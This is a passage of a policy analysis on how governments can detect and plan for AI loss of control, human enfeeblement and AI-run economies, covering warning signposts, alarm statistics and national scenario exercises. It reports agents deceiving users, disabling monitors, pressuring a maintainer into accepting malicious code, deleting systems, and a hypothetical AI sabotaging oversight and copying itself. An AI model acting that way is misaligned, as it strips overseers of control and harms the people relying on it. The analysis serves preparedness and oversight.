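AI could cause permanent ruin gradually as well as through a single catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, calls these accumulative and decisive risks. A decisive risk is an abrupt, overwhelming event, typically a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up from many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, lost trust and economic disruption. None of these harms threatens civilisation alone, but together they weaken institutions until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes a collapse it cannot recover from.

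Accumulative risk resembles gradual disempowerment, but the two can end differently. In Kasirzadeh's account, the damage eventually leads to a collapse. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which society might stay rich and orderly while people have no influence over it.

The obvious objection is that societies also repair damage. A simple calculation shows when that would be enough. Suppose that AI adds 5 units of damage to a country's institutions every year, and that the country repairs a fixed fraction of all existing damage each year. The damage then levels off at

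5 ÷ (fraction repaired each year)

If the country repairs a quarter of the damage each year, the total settles at 20 units. If it repairs only a twentieth, the same amount of new damage each year pushes the total towards 100. If institutions fail at 50 units, they survive only at the higher repair rate.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why enfeeblement matters more than its direct harms suggest. A country whose officials can no longer check a budget or run a power grid by hand repairs everything more slowly, including damage that AI did not cause. The numbers also illustrate why a long list of AI harms is evidence of existential risk only if the harms arrive faster than people can deal with them, or if they interact in ways that slow repair.

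A weakness of Kasirzadeh's idea is that almost any social problem could count as contributing to existential risk, so a ministry could use it to justify nearly anything. The idea is useful to planners only where someone can explain how one harm makes another worse, as when fake recordings lead the public to ignore a genuine flood warning.

### How hard the losses would be to reverse

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as hard to reverse. The second half of premise 2, that the outcome would be hard to reverse, still needs a separate argument for human enfeeblement and AI-run economies.

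An enfeebled institution can recover if someone somewhere still has the lost skill and can teach it. A hospital might recover within a few years by bringing doctors back from retirement. A country that had stopped training doctors to work without AI might need a generation to recover, and would have to cope in the meantime. There is so little research on relearning that we can say only that enfeeblement is probably reversible in a single institution and could be much less so across a society.

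An AI-run economy would be hard to reverse for political reasons. Strikes would have lost their force, and people who wanted to change the system would depend on it for food and electricity. How grave this would be depends partly on values. Total wages in Restrepo's model do not fall below their old level, so people who care mainly about living standards might be content, though those who care about self-government would not. Even the contented would have reason to worry, because without leverage they could not defend their living standards.

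### Objections that stop at extinction

Most of the strong objections to planning for AI risk are objections to planning for extinction. They are much weaker when applied to planning for a cyberattack that nobody can stop for a month, or a health service that cannot function without AI.

| Objection | Against planning for extinction | Against planning for lesser losses |
|---|---|---|
| Killing every last person is very hard | Strong | Weak: millions could die without it |
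| Superintelligence is distant or incoherent | Strong, if extinction requires it | Weak: faults and dependence do not require it |
| Little evidence shows that AI systems seek power | Strong against a deliberate takeover | Weak: a system can do great damage by mistake |
| Society adopts new technology slowly | Fairly strong | Mixed: it allows more time but does not prevent a slow loss |
| People repair damage as they go | Strong against a gradual collapse | Strong, while they keep the ability to do so |

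Governments can therefore reject the case for extinction planning without rejecting premise 2. Conversely, someone who finds extinction plausible may treat lesser losses as a distraction, even though a country that can't contain a limited failure has little hope of containing a larger one.

The last objection in the table is the one that could defeat both kinds of planning. If institutions reliably notice and correct their mistakes, they can deal with AI's harms as they arise and don't need a special strategy. But correcting mistakes relies on the abilities that enfeeblement would remove and the influence that people could lose in an AI-run economy. Kapoor and colleagues put more faith in institutions than most writers on AI risk do, but even they think institutions need serious reform, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

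## Horizon scanning and early warning signs

Institutions can correct only the mistakes they notice, and all three outcomes could be well advanced before they made headlines. Governments look for early signs through horizon scanning. Collecting the signs is fairly easy, but it is harder to agree which ones matter, what level would be worrying and who has to respond.

### From a question to a responsible official

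*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a guide for officials from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), explains that a team first sets a question broad enough to allow for surprises but narrow enough to manage. "What will AI do to healthcare?" would bring in almost everything, while "What could leave hospitals unable to treat patients without AI by 2040?" gives scanners something specific to look for. *Introduction to Horizon Scanning* (2019), from the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, advises teams to check that they have support and enough resources before they start, and to rethink the project if they don't.

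The team then chooses its sources. GO-Science suggests academic research, trade journals, interviews with experts, social media and newspapers from around the world. For the hospital question, reports of software outages and changes to medical training may be more useful than announcements from AI companies.

Each scanner writes about a page a week on a weak signal, explaining what it is, how it relates to the question and why it may matter. Ten scanners can produce 60 write-ups in six weeks. GO-Science advises scanners to include ideas that seem irrelevant at first.

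To sort the signals, a team can plot impact against likelihood, but that is difficult when experts cannot agree on the likelihoods. GO-Science also offers a map of importance against certainty. Companies are giving AI agents more access to their systems, which is important and fairly certain, so officials should act on it now. How quickly doctors lose the skills for tasks they hand to AI is just as important but much less certain, so officials should research it or include it in a scenario. Among matters of little importance, officials can track the uncertain ones and set aside the rest.

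European Commission workshops narrow about 20 weak signals to the three with the greatest potential impact (European Commission, 2024). A short list is easier to act on, but it could leave out slow changes such as enfeeblement every time in favor of more dramatic ones. A team could avoid this by reserving one place on the list for a slow-moving risk.

A weak signal becomes a signpost when the team attaches a measure, a threshold and a date for checking it. For example, the team could turn the signal "Doctors may be losing skills" into the signpost "Unaided detection rates fall below the national standard in three of our twenty sample hospitals." The team should choose the threshold in advance, because anyone who would have to pay for the response will later have a reason to dispute the threshold.

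Finally, each signpost needs someone responsible for monitoring it. The McGuinness Institute's diagram includes the questions of whether a policy or protocol exists for a weak signal and whether any institution is responsible for it. For enfeeblement, there will often be no responsible institution. A health ministry may monitor how well its hospitals can work without AI, for example, while nobody monitors this for the country as a whole.

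### A watch list for the three outcomes

The thresholds below are suggestions, and a government would need to replace most of them with numbers.

| Signpost | Measured today? | Reading that calls for a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss of control:** evaluation results | Yes, by developers, institutes and researchers | A new model scores much higher than its predecessor on motive, capability and evasion |
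| **Loss of control:** incidents | Partly | An agent disables a monitor or erases its logs |
| **Enfeeblement:** performance without AI | In a few professions and studies | Staff fall below the standard that unaided staff used to meet |
| **Enfeeblement:** overrides of AI advice | Seldom in a useful form | Staff catch a shrinking share of the AI system's errors |
| **Enfeeblement:** time to restore service by hand | Seldom | The time needed approaches the time the public can wait |
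| **AI-run economy:** labour share | Yes | It leaves its historical range and keeps falling |
| **AI-run economy:** share of tax from work | Roughly | It falls while total revenue rises |
| **AI-run economy:** transactions between agents | No | They grow much faster than all other transactions |

### Loss of control

Evaluation results can provide a warning before anything goes wrong. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* ran 29 tests on 13 models and multiplied their scores for misaligned motive, harmful capability and evasion of monitoring, so a model that scores near zero on any of the three gets a low total. It then ran the models through 400 simulated cases and counted a failure only when a model both achieved a harmful aim and escaped a monitor's notice. The total score had a correlation of 0.84 with the failure rate. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were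 similarly capable, but Gemini failed more often, so a test of capability alone would have missed the difference.

That result is promising, but it is a weak basis for a national alarm. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. The correlation fell to 0.57 when the researchers compared scores with failures in individual scenarios. They also built the scenarios from the same aspects of behaviour that the score measures, which makes some agreement likely.

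METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases outside such simulations in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25, the agent exceeded its task and deceived someone. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so the first case of either would be an obvious warning sign.

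Officials can also look for evidence in public. *Signals in the Noise* lists 12 observable traces and gives priority to three kinds of search:

- **Shared transcripts:** conversations that users post online, in which an AI system deceives them or ignores instructions.
- **Network records:** unexpected connections or copies of a system. Most advanced agents rely on a few cloud companies for computing power, so traffic to those companies is especially useful.
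- **Mismatched accounts:** cases where a system's description of its work differs from what it did.

Three specialists the researchers interviewed agreed that an agent's output was the most reliable clue, particularly if the agent did far more than its task required or used great skill on a trivial target. They doubted that round-the-clock activity was a useful sign, because an AI system could imitate office hours. Ordinary security alarms may also miss an agent that already has permission to use the system. In December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, asked to fix a bug, deleted and rebuilt a working system, causing a 13-hour outage.

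The search of shared transcripts is the best tested of the three. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) analysed more than 183,420 transcripts that users had posted on X. It found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that involved scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, or related behaviour. None was catastrophic. Monthly incidents rose 4.9 times over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7 times, so more talk about the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Greater use of agents might explain it, and to rule that out officials would need to know how many tasks agents performed each month, which only the companies can tell them.

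The public search is also limited because the most informative records, such as a system's internal logs, are private, and an agent running on its owner's computer leaves few traces elsewhere.

A scale can combine these signs. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines the levels of the Institute for Security and Technology's scale using seven indicators, including deception, self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. At Level 1, the behaviour appears only in research. Level 2 involves isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 involves consistent patterns across several deployments. At Level 4, incidents are widespread and cause measurable harm, and at Level 5 the controls have failed.

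In August, the institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed that summer's incidents at Level 2. But the published scale also allows Level 3 when two or more indicators appear in the same system. The institute itself found three in the UK AI Security Institute's case, in which an agent invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. One defence of the lower rating is that the agent was in a test with some safeguards switched off. Still, a government that tied powers or money to Level 3 would need less ambiguous wording. It would also need to act early, since Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that such systems may already be in use at scale by Level 4.

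### Enfeeblement

*Signals in the Noise* also warns that operators check agents less carefully as the agents prove useful, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. Officials have to monitor the operators to detect this, because monitoring the agents would not reveal it.

The most direct measure of enfeeblement is how well staff perform without AI. The Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies measured this, and airlines test how well pilots fly manually. Governments don't appear to collect similar figures across public services. They could start by regularly testing a sample of doctors, tax inspectors or grid engineers without AI.

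The rate at which officials override AI advice is simpler to collect because software can log it, but it is easy to misread. Suppose that officials in a benefits office override 6% of an AI system's recommendations in one year and 2% two years later, and that every override corrects a real mistake. If the system's error rate has fallen from 8% to 2.5%, they have gone from catching 75% of its mistakes to catching 80%. If the error rate is still 8%, they now catch only 25%. Managers can tell these cases apart by planting known errors among the recommendations, as airport security services do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans.

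A manager can switch off the AI system in a drill and time how long staff take to restore a minimum level of service by hand. If a benefits office took two days last year and four this year, the increase is an early warning, even if claimants can wait a week. British financial regulators already require banks to set a maximum tolerable disruption for each important service. However, a bank can meet that limit by restarting its software, so meeting it doesn't show whether staff could manage without the software.

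### An AI-run economy

Statistical agencies already publish labour's share of national income, but the figures arrive late, and a fall can have several causes, such as higher monopoly profits. Autor and Kausik's findings on wages suggest that a fall may not be bad for workers. The labour share is therefore more useful alongside the other two measures.

Published accounts are only detailed enough to estimate the share of tax that comes from work. Income tax and social security contributions provide about half of tax revenue in the average OECD country, but income tax also falls on dividends and rent. Tax authorities hold the payroll records needed to separate the tax on wages from the tax on other income.

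Nobody measures what share of transactions are between AI agents. A payment record usually identifies the accounts on each side, but not whether a person or a program decided to buy. Governments could require payment companies to mark purchases made by agents. This requirement would be much easier to introduce while such purchases are still rare, and without it governments would be unable to see an important part of the shift towards an AI-run economy.

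### How governments learn what companies know

Under California's SB 53, developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the law's loss-of-control clause covers only incidents that cause death or injury, so developers may not have to report near misses, which would be the most useful warnings. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act allows between 2 and 15 days for reporting serious incidents, while emergency responders may need information within hours or minutes. Companies also can't report incidents they haven't noticed. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the earliest of the test runs Anthropic disclosed in July dated from April.

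AI security institutes can look for warning signs themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology judged the UK AI Security Institute's account of its own tests the most thorough of the summer's disclosures. From the other disclosures, outsiders could not learn exactly what instructions some models had received or how many other organisations those models had affected. Institutes' remits also differ. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that South Korea's institute covers loss of control, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

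A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is long enough to test for many dangerous abilities, but not to find out whether hospitals will come to depend on a model. Access before release may also come too late for models that developers already use internally. For example, one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released.

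Employees of AI companies may notice problems before the government does. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical loss of control in which worried employees could have warned the government but did not know whom to contact. The paper recommends a hotline staffed by specialists, regular interviews with employees, and government auditors based inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. To detect enfeeblement, however, officials would need to ask hospitals, councils and utilities what their staff have forgotten how to do, because AI companies may not know.

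### How far to trust an alarm

Even a good test will mostly produce false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose that 1% of AI systems are dangerous in some specific way. A test detects 80% of those, but also raises an alarm for 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 systems:

- 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 80 of them.
- 9,900 are safe, and the test flags 495 of them.

The chance that an alarm is right is therefore

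80 ÷ (80 + 495) ≈ 14%

| Assumption changed | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| The test detects every dangerous system | 17% |
| The test flags only 1% of safe systems | 45% |
| Only 0.1% of systems are dangerous | 1.6% |
| 10% of systems are dangerous | 64% |

Reducing false alarms helps much more here than catching the few dangerous systems the test still misses. Officials who disagree about how common dangerous systems are will also disagree about how likely an alarm is to be correct, even if they agree on the test's accuracy.

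A 14% chance is too low to justify shutting down a service that millions of people use, but it is fourteen times the original figure. A first alarm should therefore trigger steps that are quick, cheap and easy to undo. Officials could order the developer to preserve its records, restrict the system's access to the internet and critical services, and have a separate team test the system by a different method within days. A precaution that would fully prevent the harm is worth taking, on average, if the harm would cost more than about seven times as much as the precaution. For enfeeblement or an AI-run economy, where a few days' delay matters less, a first alarm should lead to better measurement, such as repeating one hospital's manual drill in twenty other hospitals.

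An alarm from a second, equally accurate test would raise the chance from 14% to about 72% if the two tests' errors were independent. That would justify much stronger action, which the section on crisis exercises covers. If both tests shared a flaw, the second alarm would raise the chance far less.

Passing the test can also be misleading. In the example, a system that passes has only a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, down from 1% before the test. But if dangerous models recognised the test and behaved well, so that it detected only 20% of them, a system that passed would still have a 0.8% chance of being dangerous.

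### Using AI to watch for AI risk

Many people who do this scanning already use AI. For *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), the OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 foresight practitioners from 55 countries in mid-2025. Two-thirds used AI in their work, and 60% of those used it for horizon scanning. They valued it mainly for saving time. Only 53% of public-sector respondents thought they had the relevant skills, compared with 93% in the private sector. Data security rules and unclear guidelines also limited some officials' use of AI.

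The practitioners' most common worry was that AI's output was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. Some worried about its dependence on English-language, Western and historical data. They also reported that AI was poor at identifying unknown or improbable signals, which are what scanners most need to find. The survey also warns of deskilling among practitioners. Only 27% of those using AI said their organisation had formal ethical guidelines for it. The survey collected opinions from people in three professional networks and did not test whether AI misses signals that people catch. Today's models are also much stronger than those of mid-2025.

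A government will need AI for some of this work because there is too much material for people to read. Shaffer Shane and colleagues used software to sort their transcripts, and Hugging Face relied substantially on AI-based defences to detect the agents that had broken into its systems. But a government shouldn't rely on AI alone. A monitor may share the blind spots of the system it watches, as when Anthropic's monitors followed Mythos 5 in treating its surroundings as simulated. A foresight office that left all its scanning to AI could also lose the skills it needs to notice enfeeblement elsewhere.

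Using models from several developers would reduce the first problem, though models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes. People should also read a random sample of what the AI system discards, but this gives limited reassurance. If 1,000 discarded items contained nothing relevant, up to about 0.3% of all discards could still be relevant, or roughly 500 transcripts in a collection the size of Shaffer Shane and colleagues'. The office should therefore keep sources that do not pass through an AI system, such as hotlines and interviews. It could also test itself as it would test a hospital, by planting known signals in the material and running some scans without AI.

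## Scenario planning

Scenarios can help officials interpret warning signs by describing in advance how different futures might unfold and what people would see along the way. For example, if ten hospitals cannot work without their AI systems, the cause could be the start of enfeeblement or a temporary fault in one supplier's software.

### How the UK built its scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) began as preparation for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The team consulted more than 70 experts and worked in four steps:

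1. They chose five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that matter greatly to the future of AI and are hard to foresee. These were AI's capability, who owns it and can use it, its safety, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate.
2. For each uncertainty they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Picking one outcome from each of the five pairs gives 2⁵, or 32, combinations.
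3. They compared every outcome with every other and dropped the combinations that did not hold together, which left 13.
4. Experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a narrative for each.

The experts voted for variety, so the final five scenarios are not necessarily the most likely. The third step also involves more judgement than it seems. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 40 pairs to check, and ruling out a single pair removes eight of the 32 combinations. If the experts had agreed that people would never widely use AI that often misbehaved, they would have removed every combination of low safety and high use, even though competition might push firms and governments into that position.

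The Government Office for Science kept most of this framework for the June 2026 edition but rewrote the scenarios. It added job displacement as a sixth uncertainty, because widespread use of AI could either help workers or replace them. Each scenario now has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
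| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative to the range of plausible outcomes for 2030, so a 1 for capability still means AI well beyond that of early 2026, and a 5 for security still allows some malicious use. The security score combines whether AI systems stay under control with how well criminals can exploit them, so a planner concerned with loss of control has to read the narrative to find out which one lowered the score.

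In Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028. Firms give AI little autonomy, economic growth barely improves, and the jobs lost are mostly junior ones. Open Frontier has the same capability score as Slow Burn but a much worse outcome. Models that anyone can download nearly catch up with the leading ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders. Operators sometimes lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources, evade shutdown and cause service outages. The British team therefore considered a serious loss of control plausible even if AI progress slows.

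### Safe AI and the other two risks

Take-Off is the scenario closest to the usual fears about AI. AI systems automate AI research, and from 2029 the leading system outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. During training, it acquired the goals of resisting control and gaining influence without its operators knowing. The United States and China are in an arms race, so people dismiss safety concerns and give the system control of critical services. It covertly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy. According to a leaked memo, it may have tried to copy itself to an outside server, but each incident looks isolated and the fixes appear to work.

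It is hard to say whether this scenario meets the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, because nobody in it has yet tried to take control back. A government in this position would already have seen several of the warning signs on the watch list and explained each one away.

In Transformation Economy, AI systems generally do what their operators intend, but they replace so many office workers that unemployment reaches recession levels. Only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. People keep the final say over high-level strategic decisions but override AI "less and less", so their influence fades. Tax revenue from work falls as welfare spending rises. In the earlier worked example of an AI-run economy, government revenue more than tripled because the government could tax all the income from AI. In this scenario, two American companies dominate the market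 and much of the profit leaves Britain, so the government has less money to compensate anyone.

Augmented Growth is the most favourable of the five scenarios. Allied countries agree on safety standards, unemployment is stable and real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s. People remain involved in most tasks, directing teams of AI agents and reviewing their work. But many workers' cognitive skills decay, which causes particular concern in high-stakes industries, and many cannot do their jobs properly when the AI fails. This meets the first test of enfeeblement and probably the second. Whether it meets the third depends on how long each service could wait while its staff relearned lost skills, which the scenario does not specify.

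Good technical safety therefore does not remove the risks of enfeeblement and an AI-run economy, and might even hasten them. The Government Office for Science expects organisations to give secure systems more access and autonomy, and to supervise them less, which would displace more workers. Slow Burn is a partial exception because its AI is fairly secure, but public opposition, legal liability and unreliability limit its adoption.

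The team wrote these scenarios and could have written others, so they are not evidence that events will go this way. Examples from outside the scenarios better support the point that human enfeeblement and AI-run economies can arise even when AI systems stay under control. The AI that may have weakened the Polish doctors' skills was not pursuing aims of its own, and a firm can replace its staff with a system that follows every instruction. A ministry that spent its whole AI budget on controlling AI systems could still be badly prepared for both outcomes.

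### Stress testing and backcasting

Scenarios have little practical value until someone tests a policy or a goal against them. In a stress test, sometimes called wind-tunnelling, officials test one policy against every scenario. They ask which features of each future would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to change for it to keep working. Changes that recur in several scenarios are good candidates for early action. The British scenarios leave out new UK government policies so that officials can add their own and see what difference those policies make.

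Backcasting starts from a future that people want and works backwards to the present. Officials describe that future, identify what must be in place shortly before it, then what must come before that, until they reach something they can do now. They also separate the steps the government can take itself from those it can only influence others to take. The method counters the habit of planning only what seems feasible today, but it first requires a political choice about which future to prefer.

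A third exercise adds a shock to a scenario, such as a policy that fails, a trend that stops or an event nobody expected. In one of the British examples, safety checks agreed with leading developers turn out not to work, because nobody can test a very general system in all its possible uses.

The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the British scenarios for its own planning. It assumed advanced AI, chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. Staff then interviewed clinicians, regulators and others to check whether the results were credible. Concentrating on three scenarios allowed more detail but left out Open Frontier, in which cyberattacks disrupt critical infrastructure and uncontrolled AI systems cause outages. Hospitals would want to test their plans against both kinds of disruption.

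### One policy in five futures

Suppose Parliament required a named person to approve every major decision that an AI system proposed, such as cutting power to a district, closing a hospital ward or stopping a large group's benefits. The table shows how well this rule might work.

| Scenario | What human sign-off would achieve | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Little at first, as people still make most such decisions | It may become a formality before anyone needs it |
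| Open Frontier | It stops some errors in law-abiding organisations | Criminals and rogue systems ignore it |
| Augmented Growth | It protects human review that is already common | Reviewers lose the skill to judge what they approve |
| Transformation Economy | It keeps a person legally responsible | People can refuse but seldom do |
| Take-Off | Almost nothing | The system deceives reviewers who already struggle to follow it |

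A law requiring people to approve the most important decisions would change little in Transformation Economy and Take-Off, because people in those futures already approve them, at least nominally. They lack the time, knowledge or confidence to refuse.

Officials might not have enough time to follow the rule. An official who works seven hours a day and needs half an hour to examine a decision can check 14 a day. If AI systems send her 1,400 a day, she has 18 seconds for each. The government would then need a hundred times as many reviewers or a much narrower definition of a major decision.

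Parliament could strengthen the rule by limiting how many decisions one person may approve in a day, testing reviewers with planted errors, and making them regularly do the work without AI. It could also give them information that does not come through the system they are checking. These additions would help most in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. In Slow Burn they would add little burden, because reviewers would have fewer AI proposals to check and would retain most of their skills.

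They would not save the rule in Take-Off, where the decision that mattered came earlier, when people gave the system control of critical services. A government worried about that future would also need to limit what AI systems may be connected to. Such limits would also help somewhat in Open Frontier, since a rogue system could do less damage to a power station that staff could still run by hand.

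Testing a policy against the scenarios is meant to show what the policy depends on. This rule depends on reviewers who can understand a proposal and are free to reject it. A rule that works in four of the five scenarios does not have an 80% chance of success, because the scenarios have no assigned probabilities and are not a random sample of possible futures. A later section covers methods for choosing between policies without agreed probabilities.

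Backcasting the same policy gives it a timetable. Suppose the government wants officials in 2030 to be able to spot a bad AI recommendation, reject it and do the work another way. Both Transformation Economy and Take-Off change abruptly in 2029, so the rule would have to be in force by the end of 2028, before organisations had restructured around AI. Reviewers would need training and trial runs during 2028. That leaves 2027 for defining what counts as a major decision and finding out which ones AI systems already make. The government could apply the rule to its own departments first. It could press private firms through regulation, but it would have little say over how American or Chinese companies build the systems.

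### The Canadian exercise

Canada's exercise focused on national security. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held it in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 with about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes the method and the discussion.

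They combined five possible rates of AI progress, two levels of controllability and three possible numbers of leading developers, which gives 30 combinations. They then picked five that they thought would raise new and neglected security problems:

- **AI Stall:** AI hardly improves, but people adopt it widely.
- **Precarious Precipice:** AI does many jobs but falls short of human ability in a few key areas, and a breakthrough could come at any time.
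- **Hypercompetition:** several companies or states each control a superintelligent system.
- **Hyperpower:** a single company or state controls the only one.
- **Rogue ASI:** nobody controls the superintelligent system or systems. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota think a stall is unlikely and call it highly unrealistic that people could control superintelligence by 2030. They included controllable superintelligence because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it, and plans based on an assumption should be tested against what would happen if it were true. The British team, by contrast, tried to make every scenario plausible.

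Three of the five Canadian scenarios involve superintelligence, so slower losses mostly appear in Precarious Precipice. In that scenario, a country that adopts too little AI falls behind its rivals, while one that adopts too much becomes fragile and may be gradually disempowered. Countries may be unable to keep to a middle course unless their competitors do the same. One participant added that after deep automation, people would no longer know how to do the work by hand. The British scenarios include the same concern about skills but contain much less about how competition between countries could stop a government from acting on it.

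The Canadian report sorts policies into "no regrets" measures, which would help in most or all scenarios, and "necessary bets", which address the worst outcomes of one scenario. The first group includes incident monitoring, protection for whistleblowers and stores of knowledge that would survive an internet shutdown. The second includes emergency "kill switches" and an international agreement that could halt the development of superintelligence.

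Governments usually prepare such bets and wait, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments may need to carry out both groups as soon as possible. No government could carry out the whole list, because some of the recommendations conflict. For the AI Stall scenario, they recommend removing regulatory barriers to speed up adoption, while for Precarious Precipice they recommend international limits, if needed, on how much of society is automated. A government could write plans for both scenarios but would have to choose which to carry out.

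The discussion also shows how participants' loyalties can shape a scenario. They identified no benefits from a superintelligent system under Chinese control, and some said it would mean the end of the world, but they debated whether a system under American control might solve major global problems. Chinese participants might well have reversed these judgements. An exercise with people from only one country or profession can leave such assumptions unchallenged.

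*Foresight on AI* (2026), by the Canadian government's foresight unit, Policy Horizons Canada, added four more scenarios in February. But the national AI strategy Canada published that June covered the economic benefits at length and did not address security or military questions, according to the Canadian research network RAS-NSA (2026).

### The OECD's work

The OECD has studied both AI's technical progress and its wider effects. An expert group described desirable and undesirable futures, then explored how to reach the first and avoid the second, according to a meeting summary (OECD, 2024). This method is close to backcasting. The resulting report lists ten benefits, ten risks and ten policy priorities. One of the risks is that governments can't keep up with the technology. The OECD also suggests that governments think harder about futures in which advanced AI fundamentally changes wages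 and employment.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out the four OECD scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The paper scores AI on nine abilities, from language to robotics, and also describes variants in which some abilities lag. In one variant, AI is excellent at digital work but poor at physical tasks, so even in an AI-run economy people would still have to do much of the farming, building and repair, and could still go on strike. In another, AI remembers little of what it learns on the job, so organisations would have more reason to keep experienced staff.

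The OECD scenarios concentrate on what AI can do, so a ministry has to work out what would happen to jobs, skills or human control. The British scenarios include a version of all three. The experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted mostly expected AI in 2030 to match the scenarios in which progress slows or continues, but all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible.

The scenarios use evidence only up to October 2025, and part of them already looks cautious. In the "progress continues" scenario, AI in mid-2030 could complete software tasks that take a person up to 24 days, succeeding half the time. This estimate assumes that the task length keeps doubling about every seven months. METR's figure, described earlier, doubled about every three months up to February 2026. At that pace it would pass 24 days by about the middle of 2027. The pace may not last, and software is easier to automate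 than most work, but a government using these scenarios should not treat "progress continues" as the fast case.

### What the British scenarios leave out

The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities for its scenarios, which it says are outside the scope of its work. Omitting them is defensible under deep uncertainty, and it discourages officials from planning only for the most likely future. But a department with limited money still has to decide how much to spend preparing for the Take-Off scenario and how much for Augmented Growth. If nobody states probabilities, officials will rely on their own unspoken ones, which colleagues cannot challenge.

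Leaving new UK policy out of the scenarios makes stress tests easier but the futures less realistic. Any elected government would respond to mass unemployment, and its response would change what happened next. The Augmented Growth scenario also seems to include some of the action that officials are supposed to test, because the Five Eyes countries, including Britain, agree on shared safety standards with other allies. Officials might then credit a domestic policy with safety that depends on this international agreement.

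The full narratives stop at 2030, less than five years after publication, and a short outlook sketches how each might develop by 2040. This short timeframe suits Take-Off better than it suits the slow risks. In Augmented Growth, experienced workers' skills are decaying by 2030, but most of them trained before AI could do their jobs. The more serious test comes when they retire and people who never learned to do the work without AI replace them, which could take until the 2040s. The outlook for that scenario covers growth, jobs and security but not the further loss of skills.

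The British team's scenarios also leave out the combination of very capable AI and low adoption. The team generally assumed that more capable AI leads to more adoption, and all three scenarios with capability above 1 have adoption scores of 4 or 5. It acknowledges that laws, organisations or public attitudes could hold adoption back even if AI were very capable. Kapoor and Narayanan expect roughly this, so one of the main positions in the debate about AI has no scenario. A department could write one by combining Take-Off's capability with Slow Burn's adoption, then ask whether its policies would still make sense.

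The scores can look more precise than the method allows. Access scores 3 in the narrative for Slow Burn but 2 in an annex comparing it with the 2023 version. Neither score is a measurement, so governments should not base a policy on a one-point difference.

### Whether scenarios improve judgement

Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely, even though it can't raise the scenario's probability. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this with professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations. The second group's estimates were on average more than three times as high, although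 the suspension alone had to be at least as likely as both events together.

Scenarios for AI contain many such details. Suppose a story like Take-Off has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

A reader who finds every step of a scenario convincing may conclude that the outcome is close to certain. Readers may also wrongly assume that a low probability for one scenario means a low probability of losing control in some other way. Open Frontier describes a different route.

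Considering several scenarios can distort people's estimates of how likely each one is. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported experiments in which specialists worked through detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada. They raised their probability estimates for so many incompatible futures that the estimates added up to well over 100%. Specialists who drew on many different ideas were usually the better forecasters, but they were the most affected.

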